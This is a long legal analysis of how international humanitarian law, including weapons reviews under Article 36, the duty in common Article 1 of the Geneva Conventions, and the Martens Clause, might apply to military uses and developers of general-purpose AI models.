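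The dispute over Anthropic's terms affects how important weapons reviews are, although the courts were not deciding whether any military use of Claude complied with IHL. Anthropic's terms excluded two uses whether or not they were lawful. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only limit, and the customer's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret it. If those lawyers review weapons but not the software that suggests targets, the army could start using a model for targeting before anyone has examined whether that use is legal.

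### The limits in practice

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons, but a 2019 count that Buchan cites found fewer than 20 states known to do so. Some others may conduct reviews without disclosing them, but many states are probably already breaking the rule. A general-purpose model is also much harder to review than a rifle.

The gap between membership and practice also weakens the argument that Article 36 is customary law, which would bind states outside the Protocol. Supporters can cite the treaty's wide membership and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states already anticipated legal assessment of new weapons. But if most members do not carry out reviews, a general practice is difficult to infer from their membership.

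The practice of non-members matters a great deal in deciding whether reviews are a customary duty, because the treaty does not bind these states. Israel and the United States are the only non-members known to conduct reviews. Israel praises the reviews but does not call them a customary duty. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". In its own view, it could therefore narrow or abandon its reviews without breaking international law.

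The ICRC also argues that a state forbidden to use illegal weapons must logically check whether its weapons are legal. Buchan, too, derives a duty from common Article 1, but a narrower one that applies before forces deploy a weapon and not as early as the study stage. Neither argument would cover a model that no army plans to use.

Secrecy makes the reviews that do take place hard to judge. States have to share their review procedures with other parties to the Protocol, but not their findings. Buchan notes that this has made people doubt how rigorous the reviews are, and that several states have asked for more openness about how others conduct them. But when the ICRC published its guide in 2006, most American review reports were unclassified and the public could request them.

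More openness would not give reviewers authority over a developer that stays out of the military market. Suppose such a company publishes its model's weights and a foreign army downloads them to build a targeting tool. If the army's state has joined the Protocol, that state should review the tool before using it. The company has no part in the review and may never hear of it.

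## Whether states must make AI companies respect humanitarian law

Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions is much broader than the duty to review weapons, which applies only once a state takes an interest in a weapon. In it, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". Every state has joined the Conventions, so this promise binds the United States, China and every other country where companies train frontier models. It does not bind the companies themselves, but a government that must "ensure respect" might have to regulate a company whose model could be used in a war.

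### Whose conduct the duty covers

The duty could cover three groups, and lawyers disagree mainly about foreign forces:

- The state's own forces and officials. Nobody disputes that a state must make them comply.
- Private persons under the state's jurisdiction, including companies. Schmitt and Watts (2020), in *Common Article 1 and the Duty to "Ensure Respect"*, read the article narrowly, but even they accept that the drafters added the words "ensure respect" in 1949 to extend the duty to the whole population.
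- Foreign states and armed groups. The ICRC thinks every state must do what it reasonably can to make them comply, even in a war in which it has no part. The United States rejects this.

The words "in all circumstances" are weak evidence that the duty extends to peacetime. Schmitt and Watts trace them to the Geneva Conventions of 1929, where they meant that a state must obey the rules even if its enemy breaks them, and regardless of which side is in the right. A better argument for a peacetime duty is that a government cannot enforce the law in a war unless it has prepared to do so beforehand. A 1952 commentary edited by Jean Pictet of the ICRC said that states must arrange the means of enforcement in peacetime.

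In the Lieber Institute's *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2024), Schmitt and Watts agree that a state must, "even in peacetime", make people under its control more likely to comply. They cite Denmark's military manual, whose examples are enforcing the Conventions through national law and informing commanders of their obligations. Their 2020 article had limited peacetime duties to the few that the Conventions state expressly.

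Common Article 1 requires states to ensure respect only for "the present Convention", and the main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I. But the Protocol has an almost identical article, and Schmitt and Watts accept that a parallel customary duty covers the customary rules for wars between states. The duty can therefore apply to targeting with AI even if a state has not joined the Protocol.

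### Roscini's case for regulating developers

The strongest case for using this duty to reach AI developers is *Military AI and Common Article 1* (July 2026), by Roscini, a professor of international law. Roscini first observes that, long before any fighting, companies make many of the decisions that determine whether an army can use an AI system lawfully. A state that waited for the first unlawful attack would be too late to influence those decisions.

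Roscini treats the duty to ensure respect as one of due diligence. A state does not have to guarantee that nobody will ever break the law, but it must take all reasonable measures to prevent violations that it can foresee. Since the duty covers companies under the state's jurisdiction, Roscini concludes that the state must regulate how they design and develop military AI. The argument lists four kinds of measures:

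- Legislation: developers of military AI must assess whether armed forces could use their systems in compliance with IHL and design them accordingly. They must also look for foreseeable problems such as inaccurate training data, bias and weak cyber security.
- Procurement terms: suppliers must show that their systems have passed suitable tests and a legal review, and that someone will keep monitoring them once they are in use.
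- Information duties: developers must tell military users what a system can do and when its output may be unreliable.
- Export assessments: before it lets a company export military AI, the state must assess whether there is a foreseeable risk that the buyer will use it to violate IHL.

A state also has to prepare its own forces. Roscini wants training specific to each military use of AI, repeated reviews as systems change, and procedures for investigating incidents. On this view, common Article 1 reinforces the duty to review weapons and makes it continuous.

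This argument avoids several obstacles that stop other rules from applying to developers. It places the duty on the state instead of the company, and it does not depend on whether an armed conflict already exists or whether the software counts as a weapon.

Schmitt and Watts accept that states must make private persons obey the rules that apply to them. The less secure step is Roscini's view that states must also stop companies from contributing to violations, which an army would usually commit. If the army is the state's own, the state must control it anyway. If the army is foreign, the argument depends on the disputed duty concerning foreign forces, except where the company's help would itself be a crime. Roscini deliberately leaves that dispute aside.

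Roscini also does not name a state that has passed such legislation because it believed common Article 1 required it to. The argument is about what the article ought to mean for AI, and governments may not accept it.

### A model with no military purpose

Roscini writes about military AI throughout, whereas the company in the earlier example trains its model for the commercial market. Due diligence requires a state to act only against risks it can foresee, so it matters what violation the government could foresee during the training run, who would commit it, and what the government could reasonably do about it.

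Lawyers have described foreseeability in several ways. In 1986 the ICJ asked whether violations were "likely or foreseeable". Henckaerts, who led the ICRC's work on its new commentaries, describes a test for joint military operations based on whether past patterns or other facts create an expectation of violations. For genocide, the ICJ held in 2007 that a state must act once it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. All of these settings involve an identifiable group whose conduct gives cause for concern. But during a commercial training run, the government does not know which army will use the model, in which war or for what task.

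Governments can foresee that armies will use frontier models. The Pentagon already buys models from several frontier developers and will probably want the next ones too. A critic could argue that this is enough to oblige states to make AI companies respect humanitarian law, but most military use is lawful, and much of it is paperwork. If a government has reason to expect violations by its own army, the obvious response is to train and supervise the army better. If possible misuse by some unknown army were enough, the duty would also cover companies that make lorries and mobile phones.

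Roscini's four measures also have much less effect on a model that nobody has chosen for military work:

| Measure | Targeting tool made for an army | General-purpose model trained for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation on design | The developer can test whether the tool confuses ambulances with supply trucks | There is no target or battlefield to test against |
| Procurement terms | The ministry can set them before design begins | The ministry can set them only when it buys the finished model |
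| Information duties | The developer can report error rates for the intended task | The developer can report the model's general weaknesses and how it was tested |
| Export assessments | Officials know the customer and the likely use | Officials can assess a sale to a foreign army, but not every member of the public who subscribes |

The information duty is the most plausible one to impose at the training stage. A government could require developers to keep records of their training data and tests, so that a ministry that later buys the model can review it properly. Keeping them would cost little compared with training the model. But Henckaerts says states are in principle free to choose among adequate measures, so common Article 1 probably does not require this one. A state could instead bar its ministry from buying any model without such records.

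Published model weights are a harder case because officials cannot assess who receives them, and nobody can withdraw them if an armed group starts using them to plan attacks on civilians. If the government had good evidence that a particular group was waiting for a particular model, due diligence might require it to delay publication. Without such evidence, stopping publication would mean treating every possible user as likely to commit war crimes.

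It may also be difficult to show that a state broke the duty. ICJ judge Sarah Cleveland recalls in *Declaration of Judge Cleveland* that, under the 2007 ruling, a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide happens, although its duty to act begins earlier. If the same applies to common Article 1, a government would not break it merely by leaving a developer unregulated. Someone would have to identify a wartime violation that regulation might have prevented.

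### The dispute about foreign forces

The question of whether a state must also consider what foreign armies do matters most for exports. Hill-Cawthorne (2021), in *GCIII Commentary*, notes that lawyers have long disagreed about how far IHL makes states responsible for the conduct of others. The general law of state responsibility contains some such duties, but they are "heavily restricted".

Schmitt and Watts argue that common Article 1 adds no duty concerning foreign forces. They point out that France, Norway and the United States objected to a broad reading when states negotiated the Conventions in 1949. The international relations scholar Adam Roberts found almost nothing in the records to suggest that the delegates intended anything beyond compliance at home.

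The rest of the Conventions also supports them. When the drafters wanted one state to watch over another, they usually said so. For instance, a state that hands prisoners of war over to an ally must monitor how the ally treats them. This rule would be largely unnecessary if every state already had to ensure that every other state complied.

Schmitt and Watts add that states do not behave as if they had this duty. States can almost always condemn a violation publicly, yet most say nothing about most violations. In 2015 the United States accused Russia of serious violations in Ukraine while importing more than $16 billion of Russian goods. If the broad reading were correct, most states would be breaking common Article 1 most of the time.

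This evidence from practice is weaker than it looks, because states also neglect duties they clearly have. For example, most parties to Additional Protocol I are not known to conduct the weapons reviews it requires. An explicit legal position is better evidence. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said the United States did not share "this expansive interpretation", although it encouraged other states to comply as a matter of policy. Schmitt and Watts cite signs of a similar view in Australia, Canada and Britain.

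Henckaerts replies that common Article 1 must create a legal duty because it is part of a legal text. On this view, the interests that the Conventions protect are so fundamental that every state has a legal interest in compliance everywhere. The drafters had also abandoned an older clause under which a treaty applied only if every state in the war had joined it. Dörmann and Serralvo, also writing as ICRC lawyers, conclude in *Common Article 1 to the Geneva Conventions* that states outside a conflict have a legal obligation to act.

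The ICRC also answers the drafting history by saying that it had made its broad understanding clear before the 1949 conference, according to the Lieber Institute's *Article 1 Respect for the Convention*, a critical guide to the ICRC's 2020 commentary. The guide objects that this understanding could not bind states that had adopted the same words with a narrower meaning in mind.

Henckaerts overstates one point, writing that, according to the 1952 commentary, other states "must" try to bring an offender back to respecting the Conventions. Schmitt and Watts quote the commentary as saying that they "may, and should". The difference matters because the dispute is about whether states have a duty or merely permission.

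The ICRC acknowledged in 2020 that there was disagreement about the legal nature of the duty to take positive steps, but it has kept its position. In its 2025 commentary, as summarised in EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, the ICRC says states must do everything reasonably in their power to prevent violations by others, and it expects them to assess the risks before providing support such as weapons, training or intelligence.

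The two sides disagree less about the worst cases. Schmitt and Watts accept that customary law generally prohibits a state from supplying military equipment if it knows the recipient will use it to violate the law of war, though they think this prohibition is separate from common Article 1. The dispute therefore matters most when a state sees a risk but does not know what the recipient will do.

### What the International Court of Justice has said

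The ICJ has favoured the broader reading but given few reasons. Its 1986 judgment on American support for the contras dealt in part with a CIA manual that advised on killing certain civilians. The Court held that the United States must not encourage violations, and that the duty to ensure respect comes from general principles of humanitarian law as well as from the Conventions. Schmitt and Watts reply that a ban on encouraging crimes does not imply a duty to prevent them.

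The Court went further in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. It said that every party to the Fourth Convention, "whether or not it is a party to a specific conflict", must ensure compliance with the Convention. Judge Pieter Kooijmans did not support this finding, because the Court had given no argument for it. He also could not see what individual states were supposed to do apart from making diplomatic protests.

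Twenty years later, Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to make Germany suspend military aid to Israel. The Court refused by fifteen votes to one in *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024). It noted that the value of newly licensed German exports had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. But it repeated the 2004 statement and reminded all states of their obligations when supplying arms to parties to a conflict, to avoid the risk that the recipients would use the arms to violate the Conventions.

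Germany did not deny that common Article 1 might apply, but argued that even on the broadest plausible reading, the article required only a proper risk assessment before arms exports. In a separate declaration, Cleveland wrote that states must be "proactive in ascertaining and avoiding" the risk.

The 2024 order did not decide whether Germany had broken the law, and the Court's judgments bind only the states in each case. Still, the Court has repeated its broad reading, so it seems unlikely to adopt Schmitt and Watts's view soon. A cautious government should assume that it has to check military exports.

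Germany's system shows how such checks could include AI. It requires licences for helmets and communication equipment as well as tanks, so an item does not have to be lethal to need one. For each licence, officials assess whether there is a clear risk that someone would use the particular item in genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches of the Conventions. They could assess a language model adapted to rank targets for a foreign army in the same way, but the assessment would make little sense for a training run, because there is no recipient yet.

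The ICRC wants states to refuse a transfer if there is a "substantial or clear risk" of violations, and to keep reviewing licences after issuing them. These reviews can be more useful for AI than for ammunition, because a government can order a company to stop serving a customer through its API but cannot recall shells that an army has already received.

### Can a model be lawful by design?

Roscini's proposal to build compliance into military AI is part of a wider debate about systems that are "lawful by design". An international commission on military AI has promoted the broader idea of "responsible by design", and several states contributed similar views to a 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General. "Lawful by design" could mean programming legal rules into a system, assessing legal risks during its design, or holding suppliers to agreed standards.

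Bruun and Goussac, researchers at SIPRI, agree that design matters. A developer may choose, for example, the training data or how confident a system must be before it labels something a target. But in May 2026 they warned governments not to expect too much of industry. They found that the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin hardly mention IHL. This is only a rough measure of expertise, since a company can employ lawyers without advertising it.

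Bruun and Goussac's more important objection is that good design alone cannot ensure compliance. Soldiers may use a well-designed system in a setting it was not built for, or without understanding its limits. They conclude that the duty to comply remains with states, which need to be able to check suppliers' claims independently.

This objection is even stronger for general-purpose models. A developer can train a model to refuse when someone openly asks for help in killing civilians, which would prevent some of the crudest misuse. But if an officer gives the model a list of coordinates labelled as ammunition depots, and one of them is a school, the model may have no way to detect the false label. It also cannot assess an attack's proportionality without information about the military advantage the commander expects. The ICRC says such judgments generally cannot be reduced to formulas or numbers,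 so AI can inform them but people have to make them.

The defence ministry also makes many of the important design choices when it adapts the model. It decides which data to add, how certain the system must be before it suggests a target, and how much time officers have to check the suggestion. A law requiring the original developer to make the model "lawful by design" would place the duty on a company that controls few of these choices.

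### What a government would have to do

Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example sells its model to its own country's defence ministry and to a foreign army. The government would have to make sure its own officers understood the model's limits. The ministry would need information from the laboratory to do this, and could demand it in the contract. On the broader reading of common Article 1, the government would also have to assess the foreign army's record before allowing the sale. If it followed Roscini, it would also regulate the companies that adapt the model for targeting.

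The duty would be most demanding if the government learned that the foreign army was using the model to select civilians as targets. According to Henckaerts, what due diligence requires depends on factors including the gravity of the violation, the means available to the state and its influence over the offender. Here the violation would be extremely serious, and the government could order the laboratory to cut off access. Under the ICRC's reading, the government would have to use its influence to stop the attacks. Even under the narrower reading, it could not knowingly keep supplying military equipment for them.

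These measures concern who uses a model, for what purpose and with what information, and none of them limits how capable the model may be. A government could satisfy all of them while the laboratory trained a model ten times as large for its civilian customers.

A limit on capabilities would also be a poor way to prevent violations of IHL. A weaker model might be more likely to mistake a home for a barracks. The ICRC thinks AI could help armed forces detect civilians, recognise protective emblems such as the red cross, and choose weapons that cause less incidental harm. These tasks require some of the same skills as finding targets, so a rule that made models worse at interpreting drone footage could also make them worse at detecting civilians near a target.

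More capable models could still increase the harm that a lawless army does. The ICRC warns that if an army's targeting policy is unlawful, AI will repeat its effects faster and on a larger scale. This is a serious reason not to give such an army a powerful model. But the army could apply the same policy with an older model or no model. The government can also refuse the sale without preventing anyone else from using the new model.

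## Whether the Martens Clause could restrict dual-use models

A duty to ensure that others respect IHL covers only the rules that bind them. Where no treaty supplies a rule, lawyers turn to the Martens Clause, which keeps people in war under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause does not mention specific weapons or technologies, so it seems better suited than any other part of IHL to something as new as a general-purpose model. Campaigners already use it against autonomous weapons, but their argument is much harder to apply to general-purpose models because these are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses.

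### A compromise from 1899

The clause is named after Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a lawyer and diplomat who represented Russia at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The delegates could not agree about civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Crawford (2006) explains in *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* that the larger European powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom the occupier could execute. The smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants.

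Martens read out a declaration that left open the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, but kept them under the protection of general principles of international law. *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause* presents the declaration as a spontaneous compromise, but the historian Rotem Giladi thinks Martens used humanitarian language to secure rules on occupation that suited an expanding Russian empire. The declaration won over the senior Belgian delegate, Auguste Beernaert, who had objected to two of the draft articles and now announced that he could vote for them.

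States put the Martens Clause in the preamble of the 1899 convention on land warfare. In 1949 they repeated it in the articles of the Geneva Conventions on withdrawal, so that a state leaving the Conventions could not claim to be free of all restraint. In 1977 they gave it a more prominent place, in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. Under this version, in cases that no treaty covers, civilians and combatants "remain under the protection" of principles of international law that come from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

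Custom binds states with or without the clause. The disagreement is about what humanity and public conscience add.

### Three readings

Buchan gives the clause the narrowest role, as an "interpretative device". On this reading, a judge should use it to choose the more humane meaning of an unclear IHL rule, but cannot use it to create a new rule. Buchan argues that state practice does not support a broader role, and cites the ICTY's *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000.

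The judges in *Kupreškić* held that humanity and public conscience had not become independent sources of law, but that courts should refer to them whenever a rule is not strict or precise enough. They applied this to repeated attacks on military objectives that also harm civilians. Each attack might fall in a grey area between lawful and unlawful, but the judges thought their cumulative harm could make the series unlawful.

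Antonio Cassese, the Italian jurist who presided over that trial, went further in an article published the same year. A customary rule normally requires both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, their belief that the law requires the practice. Cassese argued that in humanitarian law the clause allows courts to accept less practice if the belief is strong enough. The *Kupreškić* judges reasoned this way about reprisals against civilians, so their judgment supports two of the three readings. According to *When state practice does not exist* (2021), international criminal tribunals often resorted to humanity and public conscience where they could find no state practice. On Cassese's reading, a court could recognise a ban on a new weapon before states had a record of refusing to use it, but it would still need evidence that states believed the weapon was unlawful.

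Two judges of the International Court of Justice (1996), Mohamed Shahabuddeen and Christopher Weeramantry, dissented from the *Nuclear Weapons* opinion and treated the clause as a source of obligations in its own right. Shahabuddeen offered three arguments:

- The Court accepted that the clause is a rule of customary law. A rule has to require something, and a mere reminder of other rules requires nothing.
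- People can "remain" under the protection of certain principles only if those principles are already in force.
- Beernaert changed his vote because of the clause. If it had only pointed to existing custom, it would have given him nothing he did not already have.

The third argument is the weakest, because diplomats accept compromises for many reasons. The first two are harder to answer. If Shahabuddeen was right, a court could outlaw the use of a weapon without finding any treaty or custom against it, but it would have to establish as a fact that the weapon is unacceptable to the public conscience.

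### What the Court and governments have said

The majority of the International Court of Justice (1996) did not choose between these readings. It confirmed that the clause is customary law, so it binds states that are not party to Additional Protocol I. Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, observes that the Court's praise for the clause as a response to new military technology gives little guidance on how to apply it. The outcome is still informative, because the majority had the same evidence of public revulsion as Shahabuddeen yet could not conclude that every use of nuclear weapons was unlawful.

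Governments took different positions in that case. Russia argued that the clause was redundant because states had completed the code of war in 1949 and 1977, an odd argument since they restated the clause both times. Britain accepted that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it. But it argued that the clause alone does not make a weapon illegal, so an opponent must still identify a customary rule against it.

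The United States takes a similar view. In 2015 it told a CCW meeting on autonomous weapons that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", let alone one that did not yet exist. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge in the *Nuclear Weapons* case, wrote in a dissent reproduced by LASG, a disarmament group, that the clause implies that humanitarian principles also govern weapons invented later. This is compatible with the US position, because the principles can govern a new weapon without banning it.

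The British reading is hard to square with the text. If the clause only refers people to custom, the words about humanity and public conscience add nothing, and lawyers normally assume that every term in a treaty has a purpose. Buchan's reading avoids this objection because both phrases still help to interpret unclear rules. It also fits what states and courts have done better than Shahabuddeen's does, and is probably the safest basis for advising a government. An argument about AI should still be tested against Shahabuddeen's reading, because a restriction that fails under that reading will also fail under the others.

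### The case against autonomous weapons

*Heed the Call* (2018), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is the fullest attempt to apply the clause to AI. It concludes that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. Critics such as Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher think the general rules of IHL already cover these weapons well enough.

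The paper derives two duties from the principles of humanity. The first is to treat people humanely, which requires the compassion to want to limit harm and the judgement to work out how. A machine has never suffered and cannot feel compassion for anyone who does. On judgement, the paper cites the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who found that robots programmed to behave ethically could do so only in tightly constrained settings.

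The second duty is to respect human life and dignity. Most people are strongly reluctant to kill, and a retired US Army Ranger's research suggests that some soldiers would rather die than do so. A machine has no such inhibition. The paper argues that even a machine that always hit the right target would violate the victim's dignity, because it could not understand the value of the life it was taking. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told diplomats that people would become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

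The argument about judgement is outdated because it assumes that engineers have to program a response to every situation in advance. Modern AI models learn from examples and can often handle situations nobody planned for. They still make mistakes, but the error rate has to be measured for each system. The paper also acknowledges that machines do not feel the fear and anger that lead some soldiers to kill civilians.

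The argument about dignity does not depend on how capable the machine is, so progress in AI does not weaken it. The objection is that nobody decides to attack each target of an autonomous weapon, whereas a person decides to fire an artillery shell at a particular target. A lack of compassion is not enough to make a weapon unlawful, since a shell has no compassion either and nobody thinks this makes artillery unlawful.

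Human Rights Watch cites opinion polls, expert statements and the positions of governments as evidence of the public conscience. By mid-2018, more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a letter calling for a ban, and more than 160 religious leaders had called for one in a separate declaration. Twenty-six states supported a ban, although China wanted to ban only use, and more than 100 states wanted a binding treaty of some kind.

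The American statement of 2015 also answers this argument, though it came three years earlier. On the American view, repugnance toward autonomous weapons would not make them illegal, even if it were universal. Human Rights Watch's case does not depend entirely on the opposite view. It describes experts as divided over the clause's legal force, says that states must at a minimum take humanity and public conscience into account, and asks them to adopt a new treaty against developing, producing and using the weapons.

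### The same argument applied to a general-purpose model

A campaigner who rewrote this argument to stop the laboratory in the earlier example from training its next model would need four premises.

The Martens Clause fills gaps only within the law of war's own subject. No IHL treaty mentions general-purpose models, but none mentions tax either, and neither omission is a gap of that kind. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg, which Shahabuddeen quotes, called the clause a "legal yardstick" for cases that existing rules do not cover and that occur "in warfare, or concomitant to warfare". Training a commercial model in peacetime falls outside both categories. When an army later uses the model to choose targets, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply, though they may leave some questions open.

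The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I says that the principles in the Martens Clause apply whatever new situations or technology develop. The campaigner could therefore argue that the clause was meant to keep up with technology. That is a good reason to apply it to a new way of fighting, but it does not make civilian research a form of fighting.

The Martens Clause protects civilians and combatants, who are people affected by armed conflicts, according to *Martens Clause*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook. A training run may affect many people, such as writers whose work the company copied or residents who live near a noisy data centre. They may have good legal claims, but those claims do not arise from a war.

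The people the campaigner has in mind are probably the future victims of an army that uses the model. Shahabuddeen's reading is broad here, since he counted the suffering of "distant peoples" and of "generations yet unborn" among the effects of nuclear weapons. But those people would suffer because someone had used a weapon in a war. If an army uses the laboratory's model to attack a village in ten years' time, IHL will protect the villagers from the attack, but that does not mean the laboratory violated their rights under IHL by training the model.

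The principles of humanity do not forbid training a model. As Ticehurst explains them, these principles prohibit violence that is not necessary for a definite military advantage, and training involves no violence. The dignity argument also fails, because it is an objection to a machine deciding to kill a person, and a model learning to predict the next word of a text makes no such decision.

The argument is more plausible at the targeting stage. The officer in the example formally decides which targets to attack. But if the officer approves a hundred names an hour without looking at the evidence, it is hard to say that anybody has considered the value of each life. A court could reasonably regard that practice as inhumane. The court would be condemning how the army uses the model, and the army could comply by reviewing targets more slowly.

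Even governments that read the Martens Clause broadly connect it with military action. In 2017 Switzerland suggested that the clause may create positive obligations where "contemplated military action would result in untenable humanitarian consequences". A laboratory that trains a model for the public is not contemplating military action, so this reading would not cover it.

Shahabuddeen describes the Martens Clause as a rule of state conduct, and the ICRC's casebook refers to the conduct of belligerents. A company developing a general-purpose model is neither a state nor a belligerent, so the clause does not bind it. Human Rights Watch seems to accept this, because it asks governments to adopt a treaty but asks the private sector for voluntary commitments, such as codes of conduct.

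The best counterexample is the 1948 judgment itself, in which a tribunal discussed the Martens Clause while trying Alfried Krupp and other executives of a German arms manufacturer. But the tribunal dismissed the charges that they had planned aggressive war. It convicted defendants of wartime acts against people and property, specifically plundering factories in occupied countries and using forced labour, and not of making weapons.

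### The strongest version

The campaigner could abandon the wording of the clause and rely on the idea behind it. In 1946, when Britain and Albania were at peace, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania should have warned the ships, and based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". Shahabuddeen cites the case to show that considerations of humanity can create legal obligations by themselves. If they can do so in peacetime, the absence of a war no longer matters.

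The Corfu Channel case is the campaigner's best argument, but it supports only a duty to warn about a known danger, not a limit on how capable companies may make their models. Albania knew of a minefield in its own waters and did not warn approaching ships. The comparable case in AI would be a government that knows a model on its territory poses a specific, imminent danger to other countries and fails to warn them. Such a government might well break international law, but its duty to warn would come from general international law, which also applies to chemical spills and burst dams.

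Even if the Martens Clause were an independent source of obligations, and overwhelming evidence showed that the public conscience rejects military use of frontier AI, the clause would restrict only what armies do. Under Shahabuddeen's method, a court decides what humanity and public conscience "require of military conduct in a given situation". It could forbid armies to let a general-purpose model suggest whom to kill, or to use such models at all. The defence ministry would then have to cancel its contract, but the laboratory could continue training models for other customers.

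### How to prove a public conscience

Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, thinks "the public conscience" is too vague to be the basis of a legal rule. Those who disagree have to explain where a court should look for evidence of it. Nauru, a Pacific island state, asked the International Court of Justice to consider declarations by experts with no government ties, such as a 1989 statement against nuclear weapons by lawyers from East and West. Shahabuddeen wanted the Court to confine itself to "sources which speak with authority", above all resolutions of the UN General Assembly. He argued that states had already made the public conscience a legal standard when they adopted the clause, so judges who applied it would not be turning public opinion into law.

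The majority of the International Court of Justice treated the same resolutions more cautiously. Many states had voted against them or abstained, so the resolutions did not prove that states believed nuclear weapons were illegal. The majority took the Assembly's repeated requests for a treaty banning their use as a sign that many states wanted a specific prohibition, not that they already had one.

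Ticehurst objects that this approach favours powerful states. If a ban depends on the practice and consent of the states that own a weapon, those states can always prevent it, whereas smaller countries have a say if the test is the public conscience. This is an attractive feature of the clause, but it would help the campaigner only if many smaller countries wanted to stop the development of general-purpose AI.

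In a guest post for the ICRC's blog, *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) reports that the General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in 2024 and by 164 to 6 in 2025, and that more than 120 states want a treaty. Nothing similar exists for the training of general-purpose models. The Assembly's March 2024 resolution on civilian AI, adopted without a vote, encouraged countries to develop safe and trustworthy systems and to share the benefits.

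Opinion polls measure what people think more directly. Human Rights Watch cites four on autonomous weapons. The Pew Research Center and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, have polled Americans about AI more generally.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | Do you support or oppose the trend towards using fully autonomous weapons? | 55% opposed |
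| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | Should countries develop and use lethal autonomous weapons? | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | How do you feel about the use of autonomous weapons in war? | 56% opposed |
| Belgian national survey, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | Should Belgium support efforts to ban their development, production and use? | 60% yes, 23% no |
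| Pew Research Center, 2025 | About 5,000 American adults | How does the growing use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 50% more concerned than excited |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | How should the development of superhuman AI proceed? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The table paraphrases the questions. The polls measure different things, so their similar percentages don't show that the public conscience is as troubled by superhuman AI as by autonomous weapons. The first four are about killing in war, which is the subject of the clause. Pew asked how people feel about AI, and people may worry about it because of their jobs or their children's homework. The Future of Life Institute's question comes closest to what the campaigner needs because it concerns development, but someone who wants proof of safety first may be thinking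 of accidents, unemployment or loss of control, which have little to do with how armies treat people in war.

Even the polls on weapons are weaker evidence than they look. Human Rights Watch warns that polls alone are not sufficient, because answers depend on the wording of the question and respondents may not have considered the moral issue. In the 2015 poll, only 34% of all respondents rejected the weapons because they believed people should always make life-and-death decisions. Others had practical objections about reliability or proliferation, which better engineering or export controls might meet. Carpenter's survey also found that 73% of active-duty military personnel were opposed, but a sample of 1,000 Americans would normally include few of them.

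It is also unclear whose conscience counts. In the Ipsos poll, 69% of Russians opposed autonomous weapons, while 60% of Indians favoured their use. A worldwide average hides that disagreement. The two polls on AI in general surveyed only Americans.

A legal standard has to be clear enough that people know what they may not do. A commander can obey the rule "Do not use weapons designed to blind soldiers." "Superhuman AI should wait until it is safe" is a serious policy view, but a court could not apply it without deciding what counts as superhuman, how much proof of safety is enough and who should judge it. Legislators can settle these questions after consulting experts and negotiating with one another. If judges settled them by citing a poll, they would come close to doing what Shahabuddeen promised to avoid.

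Many of the experts whom Human Rights Watch quotes oppose autonomous weapons but support AI, which makes the campaigner's task harder still. In their 2015 letter, researchers wrote that AI has "great potential to benefit humanity in many ways". In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told a British parliamentary committee that a ban was the best way to prevent harm from autonomous weapons. In 2017 the founders and chief executives of 116 AI and robotics companies wrote that others might repurpose their technology for such weapons. They asked governments to act on the weapons but did not offer to stop building the technology.

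### What the clause can still do

On Buchan's modest reading, the clause can help decide how armies may use AI. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it does not say how long an officer must spend checking a name that a model has suggested. If an army lawyer argues that ten seconds is enough because the software is usually right, the clause is a reason to prefer a stricter interpretation.

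The *Kupreškić* judges' point about cumulative harm may matter even more. Suppose the ministry's adapted model lets its forces carry out eighty attacks a day instead of five, and each attack causes barely defensible civilian harm. A lawyer reviewing each attack separately might approve them all. Under the *Kupreškić* reasoning, a court could consider the whole campaign and find the total harm excessive. It would not need a rule on AI or need to know who trained the model.

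The clause has also helped bring about new treaties. In the early 1990s, experts at meetings convened by the ICRC invoked it against blinding lasers, and the ICRC's campaign showed photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. At the conference that adopted the protocol on those lasers in 1995, Chile hoped for action to prevent "the development of inhumane technologies". As with other weapons, public revulsion helped start the negotiations, and states then decided how far to go. In this case, they did not ban development.

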